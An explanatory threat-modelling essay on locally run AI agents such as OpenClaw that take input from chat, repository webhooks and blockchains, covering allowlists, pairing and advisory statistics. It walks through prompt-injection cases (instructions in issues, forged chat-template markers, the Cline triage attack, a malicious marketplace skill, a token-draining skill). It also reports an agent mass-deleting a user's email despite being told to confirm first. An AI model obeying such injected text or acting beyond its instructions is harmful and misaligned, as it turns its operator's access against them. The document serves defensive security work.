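# Threat modelling for a locally run AI agent that takes messages from chat platforms, repository webhooks and blockchains

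## What is a locally run agent with remote inputs, and what must its threat model cover?

A locally run AI agent is a program on its owner's computer that passes text to a large language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a shell command, editing a file or sending a payment. Many of these agents use a model on a commercial provider's servers, so "local" describes where the actions happen and whose files and accounts they affect. Accepting text from outside makes an agent much more useful but also much easier to attack, because any of that text can lead it to run a command on the owner's machine. The text might be a message from the owner's phone, a notice of a new bug report from a code-hosting service, or a note that somebody attached to a blockchain transaction.

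Most of the public evidence about agents of this kind concerns OpenClaw, an open-source project. According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026), its developers released it as Clawdbot in November 2025, renamed it Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and renamed it OpenClaw on 29 January. An operator (the person who owns the agent and whose instructions it is meant to carry out) picks a language model, grants permissions, and talks to the agent through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack or a similar app. Trend Micro's *Viral AI, Invisible Risks* compares OpenClaw, which has no mandatory approval step, with OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which typically asks its user to confirm critical actions and blocks bank transfers outright. Trend Micro sells protection against these risks, but its main conclusion is modest. It says that the dangers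 come with agents in general and that OpenClaw's free configurability amplifies them. If that is right, other agents should have the same kinds of problems as OpenClaw, even if they don't share its specific bugs.

### An example agent

Consider an agent with one operator and two collaborators. It runs on the operator's home computer and can use the shell there. It holds an access token that can write to one public code repository, and it can spend from a cryptocurrency wallet containing 500 dollars. Text reaches it in three ways:

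- a bot on a chat platform, which the operator and both collaborators use;
- webhooks from the repository, meaning HTTP requests that the code-hosting service sends automatically when something happens there, such as a new issue;
- on-chain messages, meaning text or data in blockchain transactions addressed to the wallet.

The operator wants the collaborators to be able to request test runs and summaries of new issues, and nothing else. Strangers can file issues, because the repository is public, and send transactions, because nobody can stop them, but they should not be able to make the agent do anything. Where the software's behaviour matters, we assume OpenClaw's defaults.

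### What a threat model asks

Threat modelling means working out how somebody could attack a system before anybody does. It usually involves answering four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job?

Answering the first two questions requires a few terms. An *asset* is anything whose theft, loss or misuse would hurt the operator. The 500 dollars are the obvious asset here and probably the smallest. An attacker with the token could change code that other people download and run. An attacker with access to the shell could reach whatever the operator's user account can read, which on a home computer may include saved passwords and tax returns. A *threat actor* is a person or group with a reason to go after an asset and a way to reach it.

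Suwansathit and colleagues define the *attack surface* as every interface at which an adversary can interact with the system, and they count ten such interfaces for OpenClaw. Most would appear in an analysis of any networked program, but one is the agent's context window, which contains everything the model processes during a session, including files and tool output. A *trust boundary* is a point where data passes between parts of a system that the operator trusts to different degrees, so a check is needed there.

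The threat model must cover more than software bugs, because an attacker can also do a great deal with features that work as their developers intended. MITRE (2026), the American non-profit that maintains widely used catalogues of attack techniques, investigated OpenClaw and concluded that the most dangerous exploits may come from abuse of trust, configuration and autonomy as well as from low-level flaws.

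### The path of one message

Suppose one of the collaborators writes to the bot: run the tests on the newest branch and tell me what fails.

The chat platform makes the first check. At an earlier login, it established that whoever holds the phone could access the collaborator's account, and it now attaches that account's identifier to the message. The operator takes no part in this process and cannot inspect it.

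The message next reaches the chat bridge, the connector between the platform and the agent, which OpenClaw's developers call a channel adapter. The bridge collects the message, compares the sender's identifier with an allowlist, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and queues it for the gateway, the program on the operator's machine that receives messages and passes them to the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues describe this sequence and note that fifteen adapters each implement the allowlist check separately. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* places the same check inside the gateway. For a standard installation, the two accounts differ mostly in how they present the design, because a single long-running gateway owns all the chat connections, as OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* explains. The difference matters to an operator who adds a connector, since a mistake in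 one adapter exposes the agent even though the other fourteen are unaffected.

Under the procedure in OpenClaw's *Pairing*, a sender who is not on the list receives an eight-character code that expires after an hour, and the gateway does not process the message until the operator approves the pairing request. This collaborator is on the list, so the message goes through.

The gateway then assigns the message to a session, the stored context of one conversation. OpenClaw's documents conflict on how sessions are divided. The threat model gives every combination of agent, channel and person a separate session, but according to OpenClaw's *Messages*, all direct chats share the agent's main session by default, and only groups and channels get their own. Also by default, according to the same page, the gateway injects a new message into the active run if the agent is already working. With both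 defaults, a collaborator's direct message can reach the agent while it is working on a task the operator started, in a context that holds the operator's earlier conversation.

The agent runtime, the software that calls the model, then assembles the text the model will read. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the parts of the opening instructions: a base prompt, text from installed skills (downloadable extensions that consist largely of written instructions), start-up files and settings for the run. The conversation so far and the new message follow. The runtime labels channel history and forwarded text as untrusted context. Nothing at this stage checks whether the collaborator is allowed to make the request in the message.

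The model outputs either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request for software to act. In this case, it outputs a tool call requesting a command that starts the test suite. The runtime intercepts the call and applies the agent's tool policy, which determines which tools are available to the agent. The runtime handles some calls itself, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, and forwards others for execution on the host, the computer where the command will run.

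OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes the last check on the host, which lets a command run only if a policy, an allowlist of commands and an optional prompt to the operator all permit it. By default, however, commands on the host itself need no allowlist match, and the prompt is off. The threat model's diagram instead shows commands running by default in a Docker sandbox, a container meant to isolate them from the rest of the machine. An operator has to check the effective settings to find out which description applies. The difference matters for this message because a test run executes whatever code is on the newest branch, and on the bare host that code can read the operator's home directory.

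### Who sent it, and what may they cause?

*Authentication* establishes who sent a message, and *authorisation* determines what that sender may cause to happen. On the path above, the platform login and the allowlist handle authentication, but authorisation gets much less attention. By the time the command reaches the host, it is the agent's command, with the agent's permissions, and is no longer tied to the collaborator. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority over them, which is why its developers support only one trust boundary per gateway. The session key only selects a conversation and does not grant or withhold permissions.

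In one place, OpenClaw does separate permission to message the agent from authority to administer it. Approving someone's direct messages does not make that person a "command owner", who can restart the gateway, change its configuration and approve commands. However, if no owner exists yet and the operator approves a pairing request from the command line, OpenClaw automatically makes that sender the owner. An operator who approved a collaborator this way while setting up the example agent would let the collaborator administer it, despite intending only to allow a chat.

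In security engineering, a confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The example agent could become one whenever it reads a message from anyone except its operator.

### Why reading is risky

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words encoded as numbers) and computes what is likely to come next. The base prompt, the operator's requests, the collaborator's message and any fetched web page are all in that sequence. Chat formats use reserved tokens to mark where the system's, the user's or the assistant's part begins, and training makes the model more likely to follow instructions in some parts than in others. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence, and training does not guarantee which instructions the model will follow.

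Databases solve a similar problem with parameterised queries. The programmer supplies a command with blanks in it, the database parses the command, and the user's text then fills the blanks as values, so it cannot become part of the command. An ordinary language model has no equivalent step, because the same computation interprets a bug report and determines what to do next.

Prompt injection is text that causes a model to follow an attacker's instructions. It is *direct* if the attacker messages the agent, for example from a collaborator's stolen chat account. It is *indirect* if the text is in something the agent reads. Suppose a collaborator asks for a summary of this week's issues, and one issue contains a paragraph telling the agent to send the wallet's balance to a certain address. The allowlist correctly accepts the collaborator's request, but the attacker's instructions still reach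 the agent through the issue, without the attacker needing permission to message it.

*Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes a cruder version called structured instruction injection. The attacker's text imitates the markers that separate the parts of the sequence, so that a passage in an issue appears to be a new request from the user. With some self-hosted models the imitation can be perfect, because the server software converts the typed-out spelling of a marker into the reserved token. According to OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, the software strips the known spellings from external content and wraps that content in boundary markers. Stripping removes a specific trick, while wrapping only gives the model a better hint about where the text came from.

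Suwansathit and colleagues think this should be a separate stage, called context manipulation, in the standard description of an intrusion. The attacker only has to influence what the model reads, without running code or breaking an access rule, and the runtime cannot distinguish the resulting tool calls from any others. Their claim that the stage has no counterpart in conventional attacks seems a little strong, since a phishing email works on an employee in much the same way. But they are right on the practical point that checking only the form of a tool call cannot reveal who prompted it.

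### OpenClaw's five trust boundaries

OpenClaw has published a draft threat model that organises threats using ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The threat model's diagram has five trust boundaries.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Main controls in the diagram | In the example agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Channel access | Chat messages on their way into the gateway | Pairing, sender allowlists, gateway tokens and passwords | Telling the operator, the collaborators and strangers apart |
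| 2. Session isolation | Messages on their way into a conversation | Session keys, tool policies for each agent, transcripts | Keeping the collaborators' chats out of the operator's |
| 3. Tool execution | The model's tool calls | Docker sandbox or host approvals, limits on network requests | The shell, the repository token and the wallet |
| 4. External content | Fetched pages, emails, webhooks | Wrapping in tags with random names, a security notice | The text of issues |
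| 5. Supply chain | Skills from ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace | Scanning, automated review, a minimum age for publishers' accounts | Any skill the operator installs |

External content usually arrives as the result of a tool call and goes back into the model's context, where it can prompt the next call. Skills enter when a session starts, before the first message. So a message does not meet the boundaries in order from one to five, as the vertical stack in the diagram suggests.

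The document answers the first three of the four questions fairly thoroughly, with a diagram, a catalogue of threats and a list of recommendations. It rates direct prompt injection as a critical risk and indirect injection as a high one. It is weaker on the fourth question, whether the defences are good enough, because it grades the marketplace's controls from low to high without giving measurements to support the grades. It also states that nothing isolates an installed skill from the agent's privileges.

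OpenClaw closes vulnerability reports that consist only of a prompt injection, without a bypass of some policy, login or sandbox. This is consistent with its security priorities, which are "identity first", "scope next", "model last", and with its advice that operators assume somebody can manipulate the model. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), a public security advisory, applies the same principle to a flaw that let the agent change protected parts of its own gateway's configuration. Although only the owner could reach the vulnerable function, the developers rated the flaw as high severity because the agent "is not a trusted principal" under their security model. They replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones.

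Chat messages and webhooks both need a check on who sent them and a defence against their text acting as an instruction. The diagram needs correcting for the example agent because it files chat only under channel access, which covers the sender, and webhooks only under external content, which covers the text. A collaborator's chat message can contain a paragraph pasted from a stranger's website. OpenClaw describes HTTP webhooks as accepting external requests that trigger work, so the gateway has to verify that a request came from the code-hosting service before dealing with the text of the issue inside it. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore put webhook signature verification at the same interface as the chat allowlists. The diagram omits on-chain messages, which also need both sender and content checks, and the example agent's operator would have to supply them.

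## Who might attack it, and where have the weaknesses been found?

The example agent has more potential attackers than an ordinary home computer because strangers can send it text without breaking into anything. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts adversaries by where they start, such as a chat channel, a web page the agent will read, or a skill the operator installs. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) keeps an attacker in the analysis only if that attacker has a credible motive and a realistic way in. Under that rule, a foreign intelligence service would probably be left out if the target is a wallet holding 500 dollars, but it might be included if many people run the code in the repository.

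Eight kinds of actor seem to pass it for the example agent.

| Actor | Starting access | Likely aim | Likely route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | A chat account, or a wallet that can send transactions | The 500 dollars, or a large model bill for the operator | Chat messages, which pairing should stop, or on-chain messages, which anyone can send |
| Member of a shared channel | Permission to post where the bot reads | The operator's files and private conversations | Instructions in the channel history, which the agent reads when somebody else makes a request |
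| Outside contributor to the repository | The ability to open issues and propose changes | The repository token, and through it the code that other people run | Instructions in an issue, or hostile code in a change that the agent tests |
| Holder of a stolen trusted account | Whatever the gateway allows that account | Any asset | An ordinary request, which passes the allowlist |
| Owner of a malicious website | A page that the agent or the operator opens | Saved passwords, or control of the gateway | Instructions in the page, or a script in the operator's browser |
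| Publisher of an extension | A skill that the operator installs | Passwords, the wallet, the model bill | Instructions or code that come with the skill |
| Another agent | A channel or repository that the example agent reads | Whatever its controller, or its own attacker, wants | Messages that look like routine cooperation |
| Operator of a relay or tunnel | Messages in transit | Private conversations, or the operator's authority | Reading, changing, withholding or inventing messages |

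The best-documented successful attack came from an outside contributor. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack on Cline, an AI coding assistant whose developers used a model to sort new GitHub issues automatically. Any GitHub user could trigger the model by opening an issue. On 28 January, an attacker opened one whose title looked like a performance report but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other flaws to get a malicious package into an official Cline update, which installed OpenClaw with full system access on thousands of machines. The example agent also reads issues from strangers and holds a token that can write to the repository, so it meets the main conditions for the first step of this attack.

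Checks on the sender can't detect a stolen account, because the message does come from that account. *A practical guide to the OpenClaw threat model* (Sergey, 2026) describes SecureClaw, a defence toolkit whose threat model excludes a compromised chat client. That may be reasonable for software that has to trust someone's instructions as final, but the operator still has to plan for it. A thief with a collaborator's account should only be able to request test runs and summaries of issues. Under OpenClaw's defaults the thief could do much more, because everyone who can message the agent shares its authority over tools.

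A member of a shared channel may be able to attack the agent without posting a message. Suwansathit and colleagues list an advisory about a Slack channel's metadata, which OpenClaw copied into the model's opening instructions. There is less evidence of attacks by other agents, with only one advisory about communication between agents, but an agent can open a repository issue as easily as a person can. On relays and tunnels, Huang's *OpenClaw Threat Model* (2026) mostly discusses operators who let outsiders in by misconfiguring a tunnel or proxy. A dishonest intermediary is a separate threat that could change a genuine message from the operator without stealing any account.

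### Running up the model bill

The model bill is easy to overlook as an asset because nobody steals anything. The operator pays a provider for each token the model reads or writes, so an attacker can cause a loss just by making the agent work. Jin and colleagues distinguish threats to an agent from threats through it. Running up the bill is a threat to the agent, whereas stealing the repository token is mainly a threat through it, to people who use the code.

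In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) measured how much a malicious skill could raise the cost of running an agent. Their skill made the agent write out long sequences of numbers several times, supposedly to verify the data, before fetching BBC headlines. The user still received the correct headlines. On a realistic OpenClaw installation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, token use rose to between six and seven times the normal amount. In one configuration the procedure failed, and the agent's attempts to recover raised this to about nine times. In another, the agent wrote a script to produce the numbers, so the attack used fewer tokens.

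By these figures, a ten-cent task would cost between 60 and 90 cents. The increase is only annoying for a single run, but it becomes a serious expense if the skill runs on a schedule.

Strangers have also sometimes been able to use up an agent's resources. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-41374* describes a flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.31, which transcribed audio from Discord before checking whether the sender was on the allowlist. Even if the check then rejected the message, the agent had already used the resources needed to transcribe it.

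### The agent as a source of harm

The agent can also exceed its instructions without an attacker. In February 2026, according to Krebs on Security, Summer Yue, a director of safety and alignment at Meta, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it started mass-deleting her email and she had to run to the computer to stop it. Van hamme and colleagues argue that a threat model should treat such accidents as rigorously as attacks. They describe a model that responds to a routine request by writing a database command without the condition that limits which records it changes. In the example agent, a badly written clean-up command could delete the operator's files as thoroughly as a hostile one.

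### What 470 advisories show

An advisory is a public notice of a security flaw, usually with details of the fix. Suwansathit and colleagues examined 470 advisories about OpenClaw, dated from 31 January to 15 April 2026. They sorted the flaws by interface and attack technique. For representative cases, they also compared the code before and after the fix to work out the cause.

The advisories came in three waves. A coordinated audit produced 73 by 16 February. Another 150 followed by the end of that month, while the developers were still merging fixes for the first batch, and 247 more arrived between March and mid-April. The study also gives the distribution for an earlier snapshot of 190 advisories from February, which helps in judging how stable the pattern is.

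| Interface | February snapshot (190) | Full set (470) |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway connections | 40 (21.1%) | 121 (25.7%) |
| Channel input, including chat and webhooks | 35 (18.4%) | 119 (25.3%) |
| Command policy | 46 (24.2%) | 77 (16.4%) |
| Tool dispatch | 40 (21.1%) | 69 (14.7%) |
| Container boundary | 17 (8.9%) | 39 (8.3%) |
| Extensions | 7 (3.7%) | 28 (6.0%) |
| Context window | 5 (2.6%) | 11 (2.3%) |
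| Host system, model provider and other agents | 0 | 6 (1.3%) |

The gateway also has the most severe findings, with 7 rated critical and 47 rated high. The authors think most of the flaws have a common origin, because each component has its own rules for whom and what to trust. For example, developers of separate chat adapters independently accepted sender names as proof of identity, even though senders can change them. Some adapters did not check webhook signatures, and the command policy judged commands by their text, which the shell could interpret differently.

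I find this diagnosis convincing for the cases they examine closely, but much of that work uses the February snapshot. Their analysis of channel input, for instance, covers 35 advisories rather than 119. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) offers some support. It classifies OpenClaw reports with CWE, a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and puts 184 of them, or 35.3%, under access control.

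The ranking is less reliable than the diagnosis. Advisories record what researchers looked for and found, so the counts depend on where they looked. Command policy was the largest category in February but only the third largest by April, even though its count had grown by 31. That drop in rank does not show that command policy had become safer relative to the gateway.

Several other things distort the counts:

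- OpenClaw closes reports that consist only of prompt injection, which probably keeps the context-window figure low.
- Fifteen chat adapters with separate code can produce many advisories from what is really one mistake.
- Totals depend on who is counting. *ASTELD* (2026) notes that public trackers listed more than 100 advisories within five months of OpenClaw's breakout, while vendors gave larger totals under different rules.
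- The number keeps growing. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) gives 602 published advisories by 15 May.

An advisory count does not measure attacks. A critical flaw may be fixed quickly and never exploited, while an attacker may do a lot of damage without using any flaw that qualifies for an advisory. Counting flaws individually also hides how they combine. Suwansathit and colleagues describe three gateway and host flaws, none rated critical on its own, that together led from a tool call to control of the host.

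### Context manipulation as a stage of an attack

The same study groups attacks into six stages: initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. Five come from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional computer systems. The study adds context manipulation, which includes tampering with saved session history and skill files as well as planting text in new messages.

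Suppose an outside contributor files an issue containing instructions. Initial access happens when the webhook delivers the issue, and context manipulation happens when the model reads it. If the model then outputs a tool call that the contributor wanted, the attack has reached the execution stage. The agent might then read the repository token, loosen its own command policy and publish altered code. These stages show the operator where to interrupt the attack. If the model never sees the issue, or can't reach the token after reading it, the later stages fail.

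The stage may be new to ATT&CK, but ATLAS already includes similar techniques. MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw lists prompt injection under execution and "AI Agent Context Poisoning" under persistence, with separate variants for memory and conversation threads. The study and ATLAS differ mostly in where they place the event. I think a separate stage between entry and execution is clearer for an agent that reads issues, because it lets an operator ask what limits the damage once the model has read something hostile.

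### The yahoofinance skill

Extensions account for only 28 of the 470 advisories, but they include the study's clearest case of a real attacker. Somebody published a skill called "yahoofinance" on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace. Its instruction file described a tool for financial data, but the skill contained no financial functions. The file listed a helper program with a name resembling OpenClaw's as a requirement, and included separate installation instructions for Windows and Mac.

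The attacker split the malware up to make it hard to find. The Windows instructions pointed to an archive of apparently encrypted data, and the program that loaded it was stored at a different address. The Mac instructions pointed to a command on a public snippet site. That command displayed a plausible web address while it fetched and ran a script from another server. A marketplace scanner that examined the skill itself would find no malicious program in it.

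Once OpenClaw has loaded a skill's text, nothing distinguishes that text from the operator's own instructions. The model could then tell the operator to install the missing program, as a helpful assistant normally would. When the operator did so, the attacker's code ran under the operator's account. On the example agent's machine, that code could have targeted the wallet, the token and the saved passwords.

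Suwansathit and colleagues describe the attack as operating entirely within the model's context. This seems misleading, because in their step-by-step account a person runs the command. That step matters for defence because no approval prompt appears if the agent makes no tool call, and an allowlist of commands for the agent does not restrict what its owner types into a terminal.

High download counts and clean scans offer only limited reassurance that a skill is safe. In a demonstration that MITRE investigated, researchers exploited weaknesses in the marketplace's interface to give a poisoned skill more than 4,000 downloads in an hour. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a study of 67,453 skill submissions in which three scanners rarely agreed. Of the skills flagged, more than 80% were flagged by just one scanner and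 only 0.69% by all three. The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. One searches for bundled malware, while another looks for risky instructions, which are closer to what yahoofinance contained.

### Four ways to sort the threats

Security analysts use several schemes to sort threats like these. STRIDE, which came out of Microsoft in the 1990s, covers six kinds of harm: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. ATLAS is organised by the stages of an attack, from reconnaissance to impact. MAESTRO divides an AI system into seven layers, from the foundation model to the surrounding ecosystem of plugins and other agents. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, has a list of ten for agentic applications.

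The differences are easier to see with two threats to the example agent.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Instructions in an issue | Running up the model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Kind of harm | Best fit is elevation of privilege, because a stranger's text gains the agent's permissions | Denial of service |
| ATLAS | Stage of the attack | Execution | Impact |
| MAESTRO | Layer of the system | Foundation models, or agent frameworks if the text leads to a command | Foundation models for a stolen API key, security and compliance for a flood of open chat messages |
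| OWASP agentic list | Common type of failure | Goal hijacking | Cascading failures |

STRIDE is probably the easiest to use at a trust boundary, since the operator can ask six questions about whatever crosses it. But it predates language models, and none of its questions suggest that reading a bug report might be dangerous. ATLAS fills this gap by listing specific techniques, which MITRE labels by maturity. In its OpenClaw table, most techniques are labelled "demonstrated", while compromise of the software supply chain and theft of data through an agent's tools are labelled "realized". An operator with limited time might reasonably start with the realized ones.

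MAESTRO is better at finding missing defences. Huang's analysis records that nothing detects unusual behaviour, a gap that has no natural place in a sequence of attack stages because it is not an attack. MAESTRO also causes some duplication, since one injected message can appear in several layers. The OWASP list is short and easy to remember, but its categories are broad. Sergey puts runaway costs under cascading failures, which fits an agent caught in a loop much better than a stranger who files a thousand issues.

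None of the schemes measures how likely or harmful a threat is for a particular operator. Sergey reports that SecureClaw covers all ten items on the OWASP list, but this only means that it has some control for each one. Sergey also says that prompt injection remains unsolved.

### Working through one row of the risk matrix

OpenClaw's draft threat model tries to rank threats as well as sort them. Its matrix gives each of 13 threats a likelihood and an impact, which determine its risk level and priority. OpenClaw's *Contributing to the threat model* defines the risk levels. High likelihood with critical impact is a critical risk, medium likelihood with critical impact is a high risk, and low likelihood with high impact is a medium risk. The maintainers also describe the levels in general terms, such as "full system compromise" for a critical risk.

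The matrix gives resource exhaustion, which includes running up the model bill, a high likelihood, medium impact, high overall risk and second-tier priority. OpenClaw's *Impact (AML.TA0011)* explains that an attacker can flood the agent with messages or cause expensive tool calls, and that there are no current mitigations and no rate limit for each sender. It recommends adding these limits and cost budgets.

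The matrix sometimes gives different risk levels to threats with the same likelihood and impact. Evading the marketplace's moderation also has high likelihood and medium impact, but the matrix rates it a medium risk. Theft of credentials by a skill and unauthorised command execution both have medium likelihood and critical impact, but the matrix rates the first critical and the second high. The maintainers may have good reasons, but an operator should treat the levels as judgements and redo them.

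For the example agent, the likelihood of a flood depends on the channel. Only three people can get past pairing on the chat platform, so an attacker would probably need a stolen account to flood it. *Denial of Service*, a page from a personal project that applies STRIDE to an OpenClaw installation, calls pairing the biggest single control against this threat. But pairing doesn't block repository issues. If each new issue starts a model run at ten cents, a thousand issues cost the operator 100 dollars, and the attacker needs only a free account and a script. A high likelihood therefore seems right for the webhook channel.

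The impact depends mostly on the operator's contract with the model provider. *Denial of Service* recommends a monthly spending cap, which is easy to set up and limits the loss. But once an attacker reaches the cap, the agent stops working for the operator too. A separate budget for issues would be better, because a flood of issues could then exhaust only that budget. A limit per sender is weaker, since the attacker can open more accounts.

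A single row is less suitable for an attack that requires several things to go right. Van hamme and colleagues handle these by drawing a tree. At the top is the harm, below it are the objectives that the attacker must achieve, and below each objective are the possible routes. They rate each route, take the easiest route for each objective, and then take the hardest of those objectives:

likelihood of the harm = minimum over objectives of (maximum over routes)

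One worked example is a developer whose OpenClaw agent answers customer email. A malicious customer wants other customers' records, which requires both manipulating the agent and getting the data out. The risk score is 9, the highest possible. Putting the shell in a container without network access leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still email the records or put them in an image address that the developer's Telegram client fetches automatically. Restricting email recipients and cleaning links in outgoing messages brings the score down to 3.

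These scores come from expert judgement on a coarse scale, so they are better for comparing defences than for estimating how often an attack would succeed. Even with the shell's network access cut off, the example agent could still leak data through a chat reply or a comment on the public repository.

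## How can the agent know who sent a chat message?

When someone writes to the example agent's bot, the chat platform delivers the text with a few fields that describe the sender and the conversation. The gateway has no other evidence of who is writing. Four kinds of field matter.

| Field | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Account identifier | 123456789 on Telegram, or a code beginning with U on Slack | Nobody, once the platform has assigned it |
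| Handle | @alice | The account's holder, who can also give it up for somebody else to claim |
| Display name | Alice | The account's holder, at any time, and several people can use the same one |
| Channel identifier | The number of a group or a direct chat | Normally only the platform, but it identifies a place rather than a person |

An allowlist has to identify each person by something that belongs to one account and stays with it, and only the account identifier does both. OpenClaw's developers accepted names on several platforms before fixing the mistake, which shows how easy it is to make.

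### Two flaws and their fixes

OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026) describes a flaw in an optional OpenClaw plugin for Nextcloud Talk, a chat system that organisations can host themselves. Nextcloud sends the plugin a permanent identifier and a display name for each sender. The plugin accepted the sender if either one was on the allowlist.

If the operator has approved the identifier "alice", a user whose identifier is "bob" can get past the gateway by changing his display name to "alice". The first comparison, which checks his identifier, fails, but the second, which checks his display name, succeeds. Bob needs no special privileges, since any Nextcloud user can change their own display name.

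Suwansathit and colleagues show that the developers fixed this by removing the display name from the function's inputs, so the function no longer has a name to compare. The developers also removed "name" from the list of ways a sender can match, so any other code that still relies on a name match now produces an error when a developer checks it.

Telegram gives each account a permanent number, and the holder can also register a handle. OpenClaw's allowlist accepted either until version 2026.2.14, according to OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026). If an approved sender gave up the handle @alice, whoever claimed it next would inherit the access. An attacker needed the handle to be released first, because two accounts can't hold the same one at once. This extra condition probably explains why the Telegram advisory is rated moderate and the Nextcloud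 one critical.

The developers had written an automated test to confirm that a sender approved by handle could trigger the agent in a group. The fix kept the test but reversed the expected result. A passing test only shows that a feature works as its developers intended, so it can't reveal a mistake in what they intended.

Allowlists of handles would have stopped working after the fix, so the developers added a repair command that looks up the number behind each handle on Telegram. However, the lookup finds only the current holder. If a handle has already passed to someone else, the repair gives the new holder lasting access. An operator who uses the command should check each number with the person concerned.

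Both flaws are allowlist bypasses through changeable names, which account for 13 of the 35 channel advisories in Suwansathit and colleagues' February snapshot and are the largest group. Another 10 are failures to authenticate webhooks, and 12 involve adapters that leaked information or passed injected content to the agent. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for choosing the right identifier would have prevented all 13 bypasses. That is plausible, but the flaws that became known in June suggest that such a function would also have to control how the gateway reads its configuration.

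### The same mistake on five platforms

On 8 June, IANS's *OpenClaw Zero-Days Allow Attackers to Hijack Agents Across Messaging Platforms* (2026) reported five more flaws involving display names. Philip Garabandic, a security engineer, found them with an AI-driven tool that searched OpenClaw's code for repeats of earlier vulnerabilities. VPNCentral's *Five OpenClaw Flaws Let Attackers Hijack Trusted AI Agent Access*, a summary of a longer technical article, lists the affected platforms as Slack, Discord, Matrix, Zalo and Microsoft Teams.

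According to VPNCentral, when the gateway starts, the adapter looks up the name the operator put on the allowlist and finds the matching account identifier on the platform. From then on, the adapter may compare only identifiers. But if an attacker took the approved person's display name before the restart, the lookup can find the attacker's account instead, and the gateway then accepts the attacker's permanent identifier as the approved person's.

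Removing the name comparison from message handling is not enough if names remain in the configuration. An earlier version of the Discord adapter simplified names before comparing them, so two different names could be treated as the same. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25425* (2026) records that version 2026.2.22 made the gateway prefer account identifiers where it could look them up, but kept name-based entries for compatibility. Operators therefore didn't have to rewrite their allowlists, but the gateway still relied on names to find those accounts.

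The later fixes are stricter. OpenClaw's developers fixed the Slack and Zalo flaws in version 2026.5.3, according to OSV's *OpenClaw* (2026) and *Mutable Display Name Binding in Zalo allowFrom Policy* (2026), respectively. They fixed the Discord flaw in 2026.5.7, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-53849*. IANS says that the maintainers have addressed every finding and now enforce matching by identifier. However, Slack operators can still turn name matching on, using a setting whose name begins with "dangerously", according to SecureLayer7's *OpenClaw Slack allowFrom Authentication Bypass via Mutable Display Names*. IANS gives no version numbers, so an operator who uses Teams should install a current version and replace any names on the allowlist with identifiers.

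A chat group's name, like a person's, does not reliably identify it. VPNCentral also describes a Zalo flaw in which the allowlist matched a group's name rather than its identifier, so a message from an unrelated group with the same name could reach the agent.

### Pairing and direct messages

People probably keep putting names in allowlists because names are convenient. Few people know their own numeric Telegram ID. Pairing avoids this problem because a new user messages the bot first, and the platform includes their ID with the message.

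According to OpenClaw's *Access control and allowlists*, a sender who keeps writing does not receive the code again until there is a new request, and the gateway holds at most three pending requests per channel. This limits how much a stranger can pester the operator, although someone with three accounts could presumably fill a channel's queue and delay a real collaborator.

The code only shows that a particular account asked for access. If the operator asks both collaborators to message the bot this evening, a stranger who hears about it could name an account after one of them and write first. The operator would see a request at the expected time and might well approve it. It is safer to phone the collaborator and approve only the code they read out.

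OpenClaw has four policies for direct messages:

- *Pairing*, the default, is the procedure above.
- *Allowlist* blocks unknown senders without offering a code.
- *Open* lets anybody write to the agent, but only if the operator also adds an asterisk to the allowlist.
- *Disabled* ignores all direct messages.

For the example agent, pairing is useful only on the first day, because nobody beyond its three users should ever need access. The operator could put the three account identifiers in the configured allowlist and switch to the second policy, which would also remove the risk of approving an impostor later.

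The open policy can let strangers run commands as well as talk to the agent. OpenClaw accepts slash commands, which control the agent directly, only from authorised senders. But an empty channel allowlist, or one with an asterisk, effectively opens those commands to everyone on the channel. GitLab lists a related flaw in which the open policy on Slack caused the software to treat anyone who could message the bot as authorised to run privileged commands.

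Approved senders also need separate conversations. All direct messages share one session by default, so when several people can write to the agent, OpenClaw recommends setting `session.dmScope` to `per-channel-peer`, which gives each person a separate context on each channel. This would keep the operator's private chat out of a collaborator's session, but the collaborator could still ask the agent to read the operator's files. OpenClaw therefore advises people who might attack each other to use separate gateways.

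### Groups and mentions

When a message arrives from a group, OpenClaw's gateway checks two allowlists, one for the groups the agent accepts messages from and one for the members who may trigger it. If the operator requires a mention, the gateway then checks whether the message mentions the bot or replies to it. Because the allowlists are checked first, replying to one of the bot's messages counts as a mention but does not let a sender bypass them.

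A mention requirement stops the agent from responding to every message in a busy group, which saves money and avoids embarrassment. It is not a security control, because anyone in the group can type the bot's name, and doing so doesn't verify who they are.

OpenClaw says that letting any member trigger the agent is normal in a private room where the operator trusts everyone. OpenClaw's *Security* adds that a few workspace channels, such as ClickClack, trust everyone in the workspace by default. Trusting every member is reasonable for a family chat, but it makes the room's membership list the allowlist, so anyone who can invite people can give them access to the agent. The example agent's operator should list the three permitted senders even in a private group, because a collaborator might add a friend without thinking about the bot.

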